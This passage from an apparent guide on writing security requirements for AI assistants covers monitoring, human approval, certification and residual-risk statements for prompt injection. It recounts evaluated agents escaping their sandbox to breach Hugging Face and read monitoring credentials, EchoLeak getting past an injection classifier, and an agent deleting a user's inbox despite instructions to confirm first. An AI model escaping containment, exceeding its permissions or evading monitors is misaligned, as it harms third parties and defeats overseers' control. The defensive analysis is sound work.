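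The supplier should also lock the detector's settings before the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) notes that choosing the threshold on the same harmless examples used for the evaluation favours the detector, since anyone deploying it has to choose the threshold in advance. The test needs repeating when the system gets new tools. In one of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, the false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% when the detector recognised none of the tools' names.

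### Who responds, and how fast

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from their sandbox. A monitoring tool raised another alert on Saturday, 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue.

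According to CyberScoop, the agents had a permanent account on a service by 4 July, and scripts that ran commands as that service. OpenAI took the service offline only after it failed that day, a week after the alert, and resumed evaluations on 7 July. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked from 11 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

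No outside attacker had deceived these agents, but the delay would have helped one just as much. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that its production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but OpenAI already had an alert two weeks before the attack peaked. The company's plan to centralise and strengthen incident response addresses the delay more directly.

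Hugging Face was quicker, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they also read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials from the company's monitoring tool. A requirement should keep the monitored system from accessing such credentials.

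A named person with the authority to stop the system must therefore be on duty, including at weekends. The deadline should run from when the alert arrives, as with reported jailbreaks.

The faster the harm can happen, the shorter the deadline must be. In OWASP's example, an attack needs 10,000 attempts and the system allows one a minute. The attack would take about seven days, so reading the alerts once a day may be enough. If a file can be stolen in a second, a person can't respond in time, so the response must be automated. OWASP suggests automatic containment for critical incidents, immediate human review for serious ones and a queue for the rest.

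False alarms do more harm when the response is automatic. If the service with a million requests a day blocked everything its detector flagged, the 1% false alarm rate would mean interrupting 10,000 harmless requests daily. A milder response is to switch off the agent's tools for the flagged session but let the user keep reading. The operator can reserve a complete shutdown for signals that are rarely false alarms.

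### A weak and a strong version

A weak requirement for the accountancy firm might read: "The firm shall log the assistant's activity, monitor it for unusual behaviour and respond to security events." The firm could meet this requirement with a log, a dashboard and an employee who looks at the dashboard once a week. OpenAI could have claimed to meet it in June, since it had a monitoring tool and eventually responded.

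The strong version makes each choice explicit, with the values to agree in brackets.

1. "For each session, the firm shall record the employee, the time, the model version, the source of every text the assistant read and every tool call, including failed and refused calls. The assistant shall have no access to these records or to the monitoring system's credentials."
2. "The system shall raise an alert when it refuses a command after the assistant has read outside text, when [three] tool calls fail in one session, or when the detector flags a session. False alerts shall average no more than [ten] a day over [30 days] of ordinary work. With the same settings, the system shall detect every test attack that attempts a forbidden command. The firm shall report what share of [200] other attacks it detects."
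3. "After an alert, ordinary code shall immediately switch off the assistant's tools for that session until the person on duty restores them."
4. "Whenever the assistant is running, a named person with authority to shut it down shall be on duty. That person shall open each alert within [30 minutes] of the system raising it and record a decision within [four hours]. If nobody opens an alert in time, the system shall shut the assistant down. The firm shall notify affected clients within [two days] of confirming an attack."
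5. "The firm shall delete the full text of sessions after [30 days] and the record of actions after [one year], except for material that an open investigation needs."

If the firm has 1,000 sessions a day, ten false alerts a day is a rate of about 1%, which would overwhelm the service that handles a million requests. The second clause sets no minimum for attacks that attempt nothing forbidden, because the firm has little evidence of how well a detector would work on its email.

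The assessor tests the records by having a script issue [20] commands, some forbidden, and checking that every command appears in the log. The assessor then triggers [three] alerts without warning, at least one at a weekend, and times the response. The assessor also asks the person on duty not to answer one more alert, and checks that the assistant shuts down. A firm too small to have someone on duty at night can meet the fourth clause by switching the assistant off when the office closes.

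## Writing a human-approval requirement

A human-approval requirement prevents a system from taking certain actions until a person agrees to them. That person can prevent harm by refusing, whereas an alert usually reaches someone after the system has tried something. The accountancy firm already relies on approval when an employee decides whether to send the assistant's draft.

Catalog writers have good reasons to favor human approval. It can work even when an attacker has deceived the model, because the person can refuse whatever the model proposes. It also makes a named person answerable for the decision, and companies already know the idea from requiring second signatures on large payments. Many developers have built their products around it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a design, used in products such as Amazon's Bedrock Agents,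 in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person structured information about it, and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

An assessor can confirm in a minute that a system has an "Approve" button, but will find it much harder to establish whether the person who clicks it stops any attacks.

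### What the person needs

Approval reduces risk only if the person sees the real action, understands it, has time to consider it and can refuse.

People asked to approve an action often see only a description of it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a user ordered a pizza with extras through an agent. The user believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held two. Approving a plan has a similar weakness, because a user who sees only a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). For example, an accountant who approves "send the client her tax return" cannot tell whether the agent will send it to the right address.

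Showing the reviewer the exact action may not be enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

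Ordinary code also has to enforce the refusal. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Even approval steps built into real products have been bypassed, so an assessor should test whether an action can run without approval.

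### ETSI's provision 5.1.4-3 and Article 14 of the AI Act

ETSI provision 5.1.4-3 requires developers or system operators who use human oversight as a risk control to "design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures" that reduce the risk through that oversight. An operator therefore can't just write "an employee reviews the output" in its risk assessment.

ETSI does not define what the operator has to verify. An operator could show that the approval button works, but the button reduces no risk if everyone clicks it without reading. The provision makes more sense if the operator also has to show that people refuse harmful requests. A contract should state this requirement and name the responsible party, because the wording "Developers and/or System Operators" lets each claim that the other is responsible. It should also make provision 5.1.4-2 mandatory, since ETSI only recommends making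 outputs easy for people to assess.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

Researchers knew about automation bias long before language models. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

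People who know about automation bias can still have it, so a control should test what staff do. Otherwise, a supplier might try to satisfy the part of Article 14 on automation bias with a training slide, and an assessor could confirm that staff had seen it.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

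These rates do not prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and someone who never reads them approves 100%. Anthropic says that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay attention to some questions, though they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

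A better test is to plant a request known to be harmful. Anthropic had a vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

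Anthropic used this result to justify replacing the approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company therefore had an interest in the outcome, and the testers were not risking their own code. Still, the people stopped only six commands that the check allowed, so adding such a reviewer to the check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. Rehberger's attacks showed that the automatic check also has weaknesses, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

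People did better in Yan's study, where 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. Most of the actions they let through were fairly mild. Thirty of the 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68%. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone.

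In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the checks provided, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. Participants left the defect in place in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An organisation therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when they are unsure. Participants who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who didn't spent 5.8.

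A recent failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

Better displays have limited benefits. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned how an agent presented its work, and 12 participants found errors faster with the new version. But their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

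*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that human supervision of an agent had some success. Twenty-two people carried out tasks on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance, alone and while supervising a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent. With the agent, they avoided the manipulation more often for 10 of the 16 designs and less often for two. They often did this by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But they noticed fewer of the manipulative designs, and some of the improvement may have come from the agent, which was the strongest of the six tested.

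### Two hundred requests a day or five

Suppose an organisation's assistant takes 200 actions a day, and attackers cause 100 harmful actions a year. One employee could approve all 200 daily actions, or ordinary code could permit the ones that seem harmless and send the employee only the five with the most serious possible consequences. Assume the code mistakenly permits 10 of the 100 harmful actions.

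| | 200 requests a day | 5 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each request | 15 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Reviewing time per day | 50 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Reviewing time per year (250 days) | 208 hours | 63 hours |
| Harmful actions the employee sees | 100 | 90 |
| Share of these that the employee refuses | 10% | 60% |
| Harmful actions refused | 10 | 54 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 90 | 46 |

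Reviewing five requests a day instead of 200 takes the employee less than a third of the time and stops over five times as many attacks. Reviewing all 200 for three minutes each would take ten hours a day.

The refusal rates are assumptions. The 10% lies between the early and late rates in Anthropic's study, and the 60% is close to Yan's result, but the two studies involved different people and tasks. If the employee refused 60% of harmful actions at either volume, reviewing all 200 would be safer, because 40 harmful actions would go ahead instead of 46. At the assumed rates, five requests a day are better only if the code sends the employee more than about one in six of the harmful actions.

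*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the same trade-off with a simulated reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When only 64% of actions did, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan acknowledges that the benefit of sending fewer requests follows from the assumed fatigue, and did not fit the rate of decline to data from real people. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's study supports the general assumption that reviewers become less reliable, although those testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

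Even with five requests a day, 46 harmful actions a year go ahead. If each one sends a client's file to a stranger, approval is not enough, and the organisation should remove the permission instead.

### Using a sandbox to reduce the number of requests

A sandbox can safely remove many approval requests. In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the coding agent works freely inside a boundary that the operating system enforces, and the user gets a request only when the agent tries to cross it. The boundary limits which files the agent can change and which servers it can contact. Both limits are necessary because without the network limit the agent could send out sensitive files, and without the file limit it could escape the sandbox.

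Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. The same cut would leave an organisation that gets 200 requests a day with 32, and it would still have to decide which ones a person needs to see. Anthropic did not report whether users reviewed the remaining requests more carefully.

### Choices the requirement has to make

A human-approval requirement should name each action that needs approval, because "high-risk actions" is too vague. Turan had a language model label 125 actions while playing three reviewers. The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Real people might disagree less, but an organisation could still choose whichever reading gave it less work. The list should start with actions that the organisation cannot undo, that reach outsiders, or that cost a lot if they go wrong. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent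 Design Patterns* (2026) recommends classifying actions by reversibility and impact. Code then blocks the dangerous ones, permits the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person.

The organisation should draw up this list itself. When Yan let 35 users set standing rules for four kinds of action, they set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". They later approved two thirds of the excessive actions that came to them under these rules. Overall, this group's rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who had to approve everything.

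The approver needs to know the subject. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the approver should not benefit from the approval. An employee who wants to go home has a reason to approve the assistant's draft, so a colleague should approve the actions that could do the most harm. A second approver adds little if both approvers rely on the same misleading summary.

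**What the approver sees.** Ordinary code should build the approval screen from the action itself, showing the actual recipient, full text and files. The approver should not base the decision on the model's explanation, because a deceived model may give a convincing reason for a harmful action. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automatic check for this reason.

A daily limit on approval requests protects the approver's attention and makes it harder for an attacker to bury a harmful request among dozens of harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a system that sent most routine actions for approval let such an attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. Requests above the limit should wait or go to another approver. An attacker could then delay the organisation's work by triggering many requests, but this usually does less harm than the theft of a file.

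If nobody answers an approval request, the system should treat the silence as a refusal. If it approves unanswered requests after a time limit, an attacker only has to wait until nobody is at work. When Anthropic's automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks the user. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the process ends.

### A requirement that tests the reviewers

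A weak requirement for the accountancy firm would be "A person shall approve high-risk actions." The version below adds the missing choices, with brackets around the values that need to be agreed.

1. "A person shall approve each of these actions before it happens: sending a draft from a session in which the assistant opened a client's file, permanently deleting a file, and changing bank details. Ordinary code shall hold the action until then. The assistant shall have no means of approving it."
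2. "The approval screen shall show the full address of every recipient, the complete text, every attachment and any change to existing data. Ordinary code shall take these from the action itself."
3. "Approvers shall have worked with the client's files for at least [six months]. The employee who gave the assistant the task shall not approve a change to bank details."
4. "No approver shall receive more than [five] requests a day. A request without an answer after [four hours] shall count as refused. Each approval shall cover one action, and any change to the action shall cancel it."
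5. "Every [six months], the firm shall plant [60] harmful requests among the real ones, spread across all approvers and at different times of day. Approvers shall refuse at least [80%] of them, and no more than [5%] of harmless requests. Ordinary code shall stop a planted action even if someone approves it, and the firm shall tell the approver about the mistake the same day."
6. "If the approvers miss either target, the assistant shall lose the ability to prepare the affected actions until they pass a new test."

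The limit on refusing harmless requests is needed because an approver could otherwise pass by refusing everything. The planted requests should include subtle ones, such as a request with the right client's tax return for the wrong year or an address with one letter changed. Someone other than the approvers has to write them, and the firm should change them for every test.

Approvers who expect planted requests will probably read more carefully. This makes the test slightly unrealistic, but it also improves the control for as long as the firm keeps testing. Telling approvers about their mistakes may help too. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the gain.

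Sixty requests give only a rough measurement. If approvers refuse 48 of them (80%), the true refusal rate could be between about 68% and 88%, at 95% confidence. The firm should also check each approver's results, because the overall rate can look good even if one of the 12 approvers never reads the requests.

The assessor checks the records of these tests and plants [ten] new requests without warning. The assessor then uses a script to attempt each listed action without approval, changes a recipient after an approval, and leaves one request unanswered. The firm fails if any of these actions goes ahead.

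## Stating what a passed assessment shows

Suppose the accountancy firm's assistant passes every test in its contract, and a partner wants to tell clients that it is "independently assessed as secure against prompt injection". That claim is broader than the assessor's findings. Once the assistant had read outside text, a script could not make it send data, and approvers refused enough of the planted requests to pass. But the assessor also recorded how often hidden instructions changed a summary, so some injections worked.

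An assessor can find that a control exists, that it operates as described, or that it reduces attacks by a measured amount. For an injection detector on the firm's incoming email, the findings might read:

- **Existence:** "The detector is installed and covers every mailbox."
- **Operation:** "The detector flagged a known sample and alerted the person on duty."
- **Effect:** "Hidden instructions changed the assistant's output in 60 of 300 test emails with the detector off, and in 12 with it on."

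A company can install a detector and leave it switched off. Even a detector that works as its manual describes can miss most attacks.

### What examining, interviewing and testing can support

Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, an assessor determines whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". NIST defines the desired outcome in terms of meeting the system's requirements. If the requirement is to run a detector, then a running detector is the desired outcome, and the assessor can find in favour of the control on all three points without measuring how the detector performs against attacks.

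The assessor gathers evidence with the examine, interview and test methods in SP 800-53A. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) defines the same methods for companies that handle sensitive government data. Examining means studying documents, mechanisms or activities. Interviewing means discussing them with the people involved. Testing means running a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing its actual and expected behaviour.

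| Method | What the assessor does with the detector | Finding it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads the settings and the alert log | The detector exists; the log may show that it has operated |
| Interview | Asks staff who adjusts it and what they do after an alert | Staff know their duties; their account of its operation needs checking |
| Test with a known sample | Sends one email that the detector should flag | The detector operates |
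| Test with and without the detector | Sends the same [300] attacks twice | The detector reduces these attacks by this amount |

The last two rows are both "tests" in NIST's sense. They differ in the expected behaviour the assessor writes down beforehand, so a reader who sees only "tested" in a report can't tell which one took place.

When ordinary code enforces a restriction, testing whether the restriction operates comes close to testing whether it stops an attack. If the assessor's script shows that the code refuses a command, an attacker who deceives the model can't use that command either.

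Each part of an assessment ends in a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Ross and Pillitteri explain that "other than satisfied" may mean only that the assessor could not get enough information. They also do not specify how many methods an assessor must use, so a finding of "satisfied" may rest on documents alone. They use the word "compliance" for the claim that all this evidence supports.

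The methods also vary in thoroughness. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for an older edition of the catalog, distinguishes basic, focused and comprehensive levels. At the basic level, an assessor reviewing a document looks for the required content and obvious errors. At the comprehensive level, the assessor analyses it thoroughly enough to have good grounds for believing it is correct and complete. A summary should distinguish "satisfied: basic review of the policy" from "satisfied: 96 forbidden commands attempted with knowledge of the source code".

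Penetration testing, in which the assessor plays an attacker, gives the most direct evidence of whether a control works. According to the online notes *800-53a*, which summarise NIST's volume, such a test should define the attacker it imitates and the time and resources that attacker may use. The effort needed to break in then indicates how well the system resists that attacker, so a report that omits it leaves out most of the result.

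### Assessing ETSI's provisions

In January 2026, the public-sector news site Wired-Gov reported that ETSI was still developing TS 104 216, a conformity assessment specification to accompany its AI standard, EN 304 223. Whatever methods the specification contains, assessors who use it will have to start from the provisions in EN 304 223, and the wording of those provisions limits what they can find.

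| Provision | Evidence an assessor could ask for | Strongest finding |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-2: report unresolved threats | The notice and proof that operators received it | The notice exists |
| 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | [20] actions carried out by the assessor, all of them in the log | Logging operates |
| 5.1.4-3: verify technical measures for human oversight | Results from planted harmful requests | Oversight stops a measured share of them |
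| 5.1.2-2: withstand adversarial attacks | Attack tests, if the parties have agreed on the attacks and a limit | The system stayed within the limit in those tests |

Because ETSI does not define "withstand", one assessor could record provision 5.1.2-2 as satisfied after reading the design documents, while another could do so only after a month of attacks. Anyone relying on a certificate of conformity with the ETSI standard should therefore ask how the assessor tested that provision.

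### Problems that remain under perfect compliance

An organisation can satisfy every control in a standard and still have serious weaknesses. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) looked for such weaknesses in three US standards: the tax authority's rules for federal tax data, the payment card standard PCI DSS, and one of the rules for protecting the electric grid. Six researchers read the standards line by line, with at least three on each, and assumed that an organisation did exactly what the text required.

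They found 148 problems and asked four experts who worked with the standards to judge 49 of them, including all the most serious ones. An expert confirmed a problem if he had seen it cause security concerns in practice, and called it plausible if he had not seen this but thought it could happen elsewhere.

| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
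|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Some problems came from missing steps. The tax rules described how to restore a backup after an attack but did not require organisations to check that the backup was clean. Others came from phrases that excused the organisation. The grid standard required systems to authenticate their users "where technically feasible", so old equipment without passwords could comply. A control that requires an AI system to resist injection "where feasible" would likewise allow a system that cannot resist it to comply.

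Two payment card rules discouraged safeguards. They required assessors to make extra checks if a company used certain kinds of wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so a company without these safeguards could not fail those checks.

The four experts had all seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, although NIST told the researchers that such programmes were never meant for that. A payment card assessor also told the team that companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two people full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. An honest assessor who visits the following week will find working controls but learn little about the other eleven months.

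The study is better evidence of gaps in the standards than of how much harm the gaps do. Stevens and colleagues did not count breaches or compare compliant organisations with others, and the experts did not judge the remaining 99 problems. The grid expert, who had helped to write the grid standards, pointed out that other documents in that set cover some of what the researchers found missing. The texts are also old. The study used the 2016 version of the payment card standard, and one section has since changed in response to the study.

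The paper also cites the retailer Target, which auditors certified as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, two months before a massive data breach. This case alone doesn't show whether the standard was too weak, the auditors missed something, or the company let its controls slip, but it does show that even a recent certificate may give customers little assurance about the following month.

### Evidence that basic controls help

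The best-known figure in favour of certification comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme. It certifies organisations with five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, security updates, access control and malware protection. The government has cited insurance data in which organisations with these controls made 92% fewer claims than those without.

The number is impressive, and there is good reason to expect an effect, because many attacks use flaws for which an update already exists or passwords that nobody changed, and the five controls deal with both directly. But organisations choose whether to seek a certificate, and those that do may already have better staff, more careful managers or simpler computer systems.

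A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose careful firms make 2 claims a year per 1,000 firms and careless ones make 40, and that a certificate changes nothing. If nine in ten certified firms are careful, but only two in ten of the others are, the claims per 1,000 firms are:

- certified: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8
- uncertified: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 40 = 32.4

Under these assumptions, certified firms make 82% fewer claims even though the certificate does nothing. The assumptions are extreme, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole 92%, but it could explain a good part of it.

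Insurance adds further distortions. Smaller UK firms can receive cyber insurance with their certificate, so the insured group includes firms that might never have bought a policy. A firm that seeks insurance on its own may do so because it expects trouble. Claims also depend on what each policy covers. A fairer test would follow the same firms before and after certification, or compare firms that certified because a customer required it with similar firms that faced no such requirement.

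A smaller study found no visible benefit from a different kind of certificate. In *“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*, Mandal, Ami and colleagues examined 11 certified phone apps that control household devices and found 35 vulnerabilities, such as weak encryption, in nine of them. They found 22 vulnerabilities in eight of 11 comparable apps without certificates. The sample is too small to show that certification makes apps less secure.

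The researchers could not prove that the certified apps broke the standard, because its criteria were ambiguous and included phrases like "where possible". One app's code disguised a weak encryption setting as a stronger one. An assessor who only searched the code for the weak setting's name would have missed it.

These results are easier to reconcile given what is already known about each control. Decades of experience show that installing updates removes known flaws, so when an assessor finds that a company installs them on time, a reader can reasonably infer that some attacks will fail. No comparable experience supports injection detectors, several of which barely slowed the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues. A reader who learns that a detector exists or operates can therefore infer almost nothing about its effect until somebody measures it.

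### EchoLeak and the certificates for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's work email, documents and chats. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security published details of a flaw it called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an email that led Copilot to disclose data from the user's files and messages, without the user clicking anything. The attack also got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

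Microsoft appears to have obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Copilot in the spring of 2025, after Aim Security had privately reported the flaw and before the public learned of it. Microsoft 365 as a whole also had ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports. To know whether these covered Copilot on a given day, a customer would have had to read the scope and dates of each one, because a certificate for a family of products may not include the newest product.

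| Document | What the auditor attests | Did EchoLeak contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation has a management system for AI, with policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The organisation has a management system for information security | No |
| SOC 2 report (Type 2) | The controls that the company described were suitably designed and operated over a stated period | Not by itself; it depends on the controls described |

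A company can assess its risks diligently and still release a product with a serious flaw. None of these documents normally claims that outsiders cannot deceive the product by email. EchoLeak would have contradicted a finding such as "no text in an email can make Copilot send data outside the company". To support that finding, an assessor would have needed to look for every route by which data could leave, as in the accountancy firm's test of links and images in drafts, and might still have missed the one that Aim Security found.

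It would therefore be unfair to call the certificates false. No auditor had claimed that Copilot was safe to give access to confidential files, even if customers took the certificates as evidence that it was.

### How a narrow finding becomes a broad claim

A buyer can end up with a false belief even if nobody lies. For example, the accountancy firm's supplier might hire an assessor to test its detector.

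| Stage | Wording | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's report | "On 3 March, the detector in version 4.1 flagged 188 of 200 emails from a public collection of attacks." | |
| Certificate | "Controls against prompt injection are in place and operating effectively." | The version, the type of attack and the 12 emails that got through |
| Sales page | "Certified protection against prompt injection" | That the assessor certified a control and not the result |
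| Buyer's questionnaire | "Does the product prevent prompt injection? Yes." | That any attack can succeed |

Each step has an ordinary explanation. The supplier keeps the report confidential because it contains details an attacker could use. The certificate has to fit on a page. The salesperson wants a short phrase, and the buyer's form has boxes only for "yes" and "no".

Mandal and colleagues point out that vendors choose and pay the companies that certify them, so a vendor has little reason to pick the most thorough one. These companies get their licences for following the right procedures, whether or not they are good at finding flaws. Yet most of the 173 users in the team's survey trusted certified apps to be secure, even after reading about ways certification could fail.

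The certified version of an app was also seldom the latest one, so the badge a buyer sees next to the current version may reflect a test of an older one. When the team checked newer versions of the nine vulnerable apps, six were as vulnerable as before or more so.

A certification body can prevent some of this in its contract. It can write one sentence stating the version, date, test and result, and allow the supplier to advertise the certificate only with that sentence in full. For the example above, the sentence would be "In March 2026, version 4.1 flagged 188 of 200 known attacks; nobody tested new ones."

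### Why buyers and insurers want a simple answer

Buyers and insurers have good reasons to want a simple label. An insurer with 10,000 small customers can't study each one's test results. At 20 minutes per customer, the reading alone would take over 3,300 hours, about two years of work for one person. A school that buys an email assistant may have nobody who could understand the report, and without a simple label it may choose by price. After an attack, a supplier can also point to a long list of qualifications as proof that the buyer knew the risk. Even an imperfect label may prompt a small firm to install its updates.

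A simple answer need not be a vague one, though. An insurer could replace "Do you have protection against prompt injection?" with two questions:

- "Can the assistant send, share or delete anything after it has read text from outside the company?"
- "What is the largest payment it can make without a person's approval?"

The answers are one word and one number. An assessor can check both with a script, and both are directly relevant to the size of a claim. Like the original question, they do not cover a distorted summary that leads to bad advice.

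For certificates, Stevens and colleagues suggest a third category, besides compliant and non-compliant, for requirements that an organisation has no feasible way to meet. The organisation would not be punished, but auditors and administrators would see that the situation is unsatisfactory and needs further precautions. A requirement to prevent prompt injection fits this category, and the certificate could mark it "no reliable safeguard exists; effects limited".

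Organisations would be tempted to claim the third category for anything difficult or expensive. The catalog should therefore list the threats that qualify, and allow an organisation to use the mark only if it publishes a statement of the residual risk.

### A residual-risk statement

The following statement is for the accountancy firm's assistant. The results are invented, and brackets mark the values that another organisation would replace.

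| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| System and use | Email assistant, version [4.1], with [model and version]. It searches client files and drafts replies for [40] employees. |
| Threat | Text from outsiders that makes the assistant act against the interests of the firm or its clients. |
| Tests done | [3 to 7 March], by [assessor], who had the source code. A script attempted [24] forbidden commands after loading each of [four] kinds of outside text. The assessor also hid instructions in [200] different emails, with one attempt each. |
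| Result | None of the [96] forbidden commands ran. Hidden instructions changed [14] of the [200] summaries and drafts. |
| Not tested | Attackers who revise an email after seeing the result; instructions in images and scanned documents; a poisoned model; languages other than [English]. |
| Remaining risk | An employee may rely on a distorted summary, or send a draft that contains something the client should not see. |
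| Decision | Accepted for searching and drafting. Refused for [paying invoices]. |
| Accepted by | [Name], managing partner, on [14 March]. The firm sent this statement to its clients on [21 March]. |
| Expires | [14 September]. Ordinary code shall then cut off access to client files unless the partner has signed a new statement. |
| Test again sooner if | The model, a tool, a permission, a data source or the mail program changes; monitoring confirms an attack; or anyone reports a successful attack on the same product. |

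Fourteen out of 200 is 7%, and the true rate for emails like these could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. The statement gives the counts so that readers can calculate this range. "93% effective" would omit both the size of the test and the kind of attack.

The assessor should write the entry listing what was not tested, because the firm has an interest in keeping it short and may not know which attacks the assessor left out. If the entry says "none", it is almost certainly wrong.

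The person who accepts the risk should have the authority to stop the assistant's use and be accountable for the loss, which rules out the supplier and the assessor. In NIST's process, as the notes *800-53a* describe it, senior leaders decide whether to accept a risk after the assessor reports. But a partner can accept a risk only on the firm's behalf, and the clients' files are also at stake. The firm should therefore let a client who has read the statement prevent the assistant from accessing its files.

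The statement needs both an expiry date and a list of events that would void it. If it had only a date, the supplier could replace the model a week after the test and the firm could rely on the old result for months. A list of events alone would leave the statement valid for years if nothing in the product changed, even as attackers got better. ETSI (2026) goes further in TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuing assessment, arguing that one-off audits no longer suffice for AI systems that keep changing. The firm could automate the script's 96 commands and run them every night, but it would still need a person to invent new attacks.

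The decision entry has to offer refusal as a real choice, because somebody will eventually sign a form that only has a line for accepting the risk.

Suppose the firm wants the assistant to pay emailed invoices of up to £50,000, and none of 200 malicious test emails produces a wrong payment. By the 3/n rule, malicious emails could still succeed 1.5% of the time. At that rate, a fraudster who sends 20 of them has about a 26% chance of getting at least one payment, if the attempts are independent. The bank may be unable to recover the money, and a firm of this size can't afford to lose it. The partner could lower the limit to £200 and enforce it in ordinary code, or require a person to approve each payment. If neither is practical, she should refuse the use and record her reasons, so that anyone who proposes it again has to address them first.
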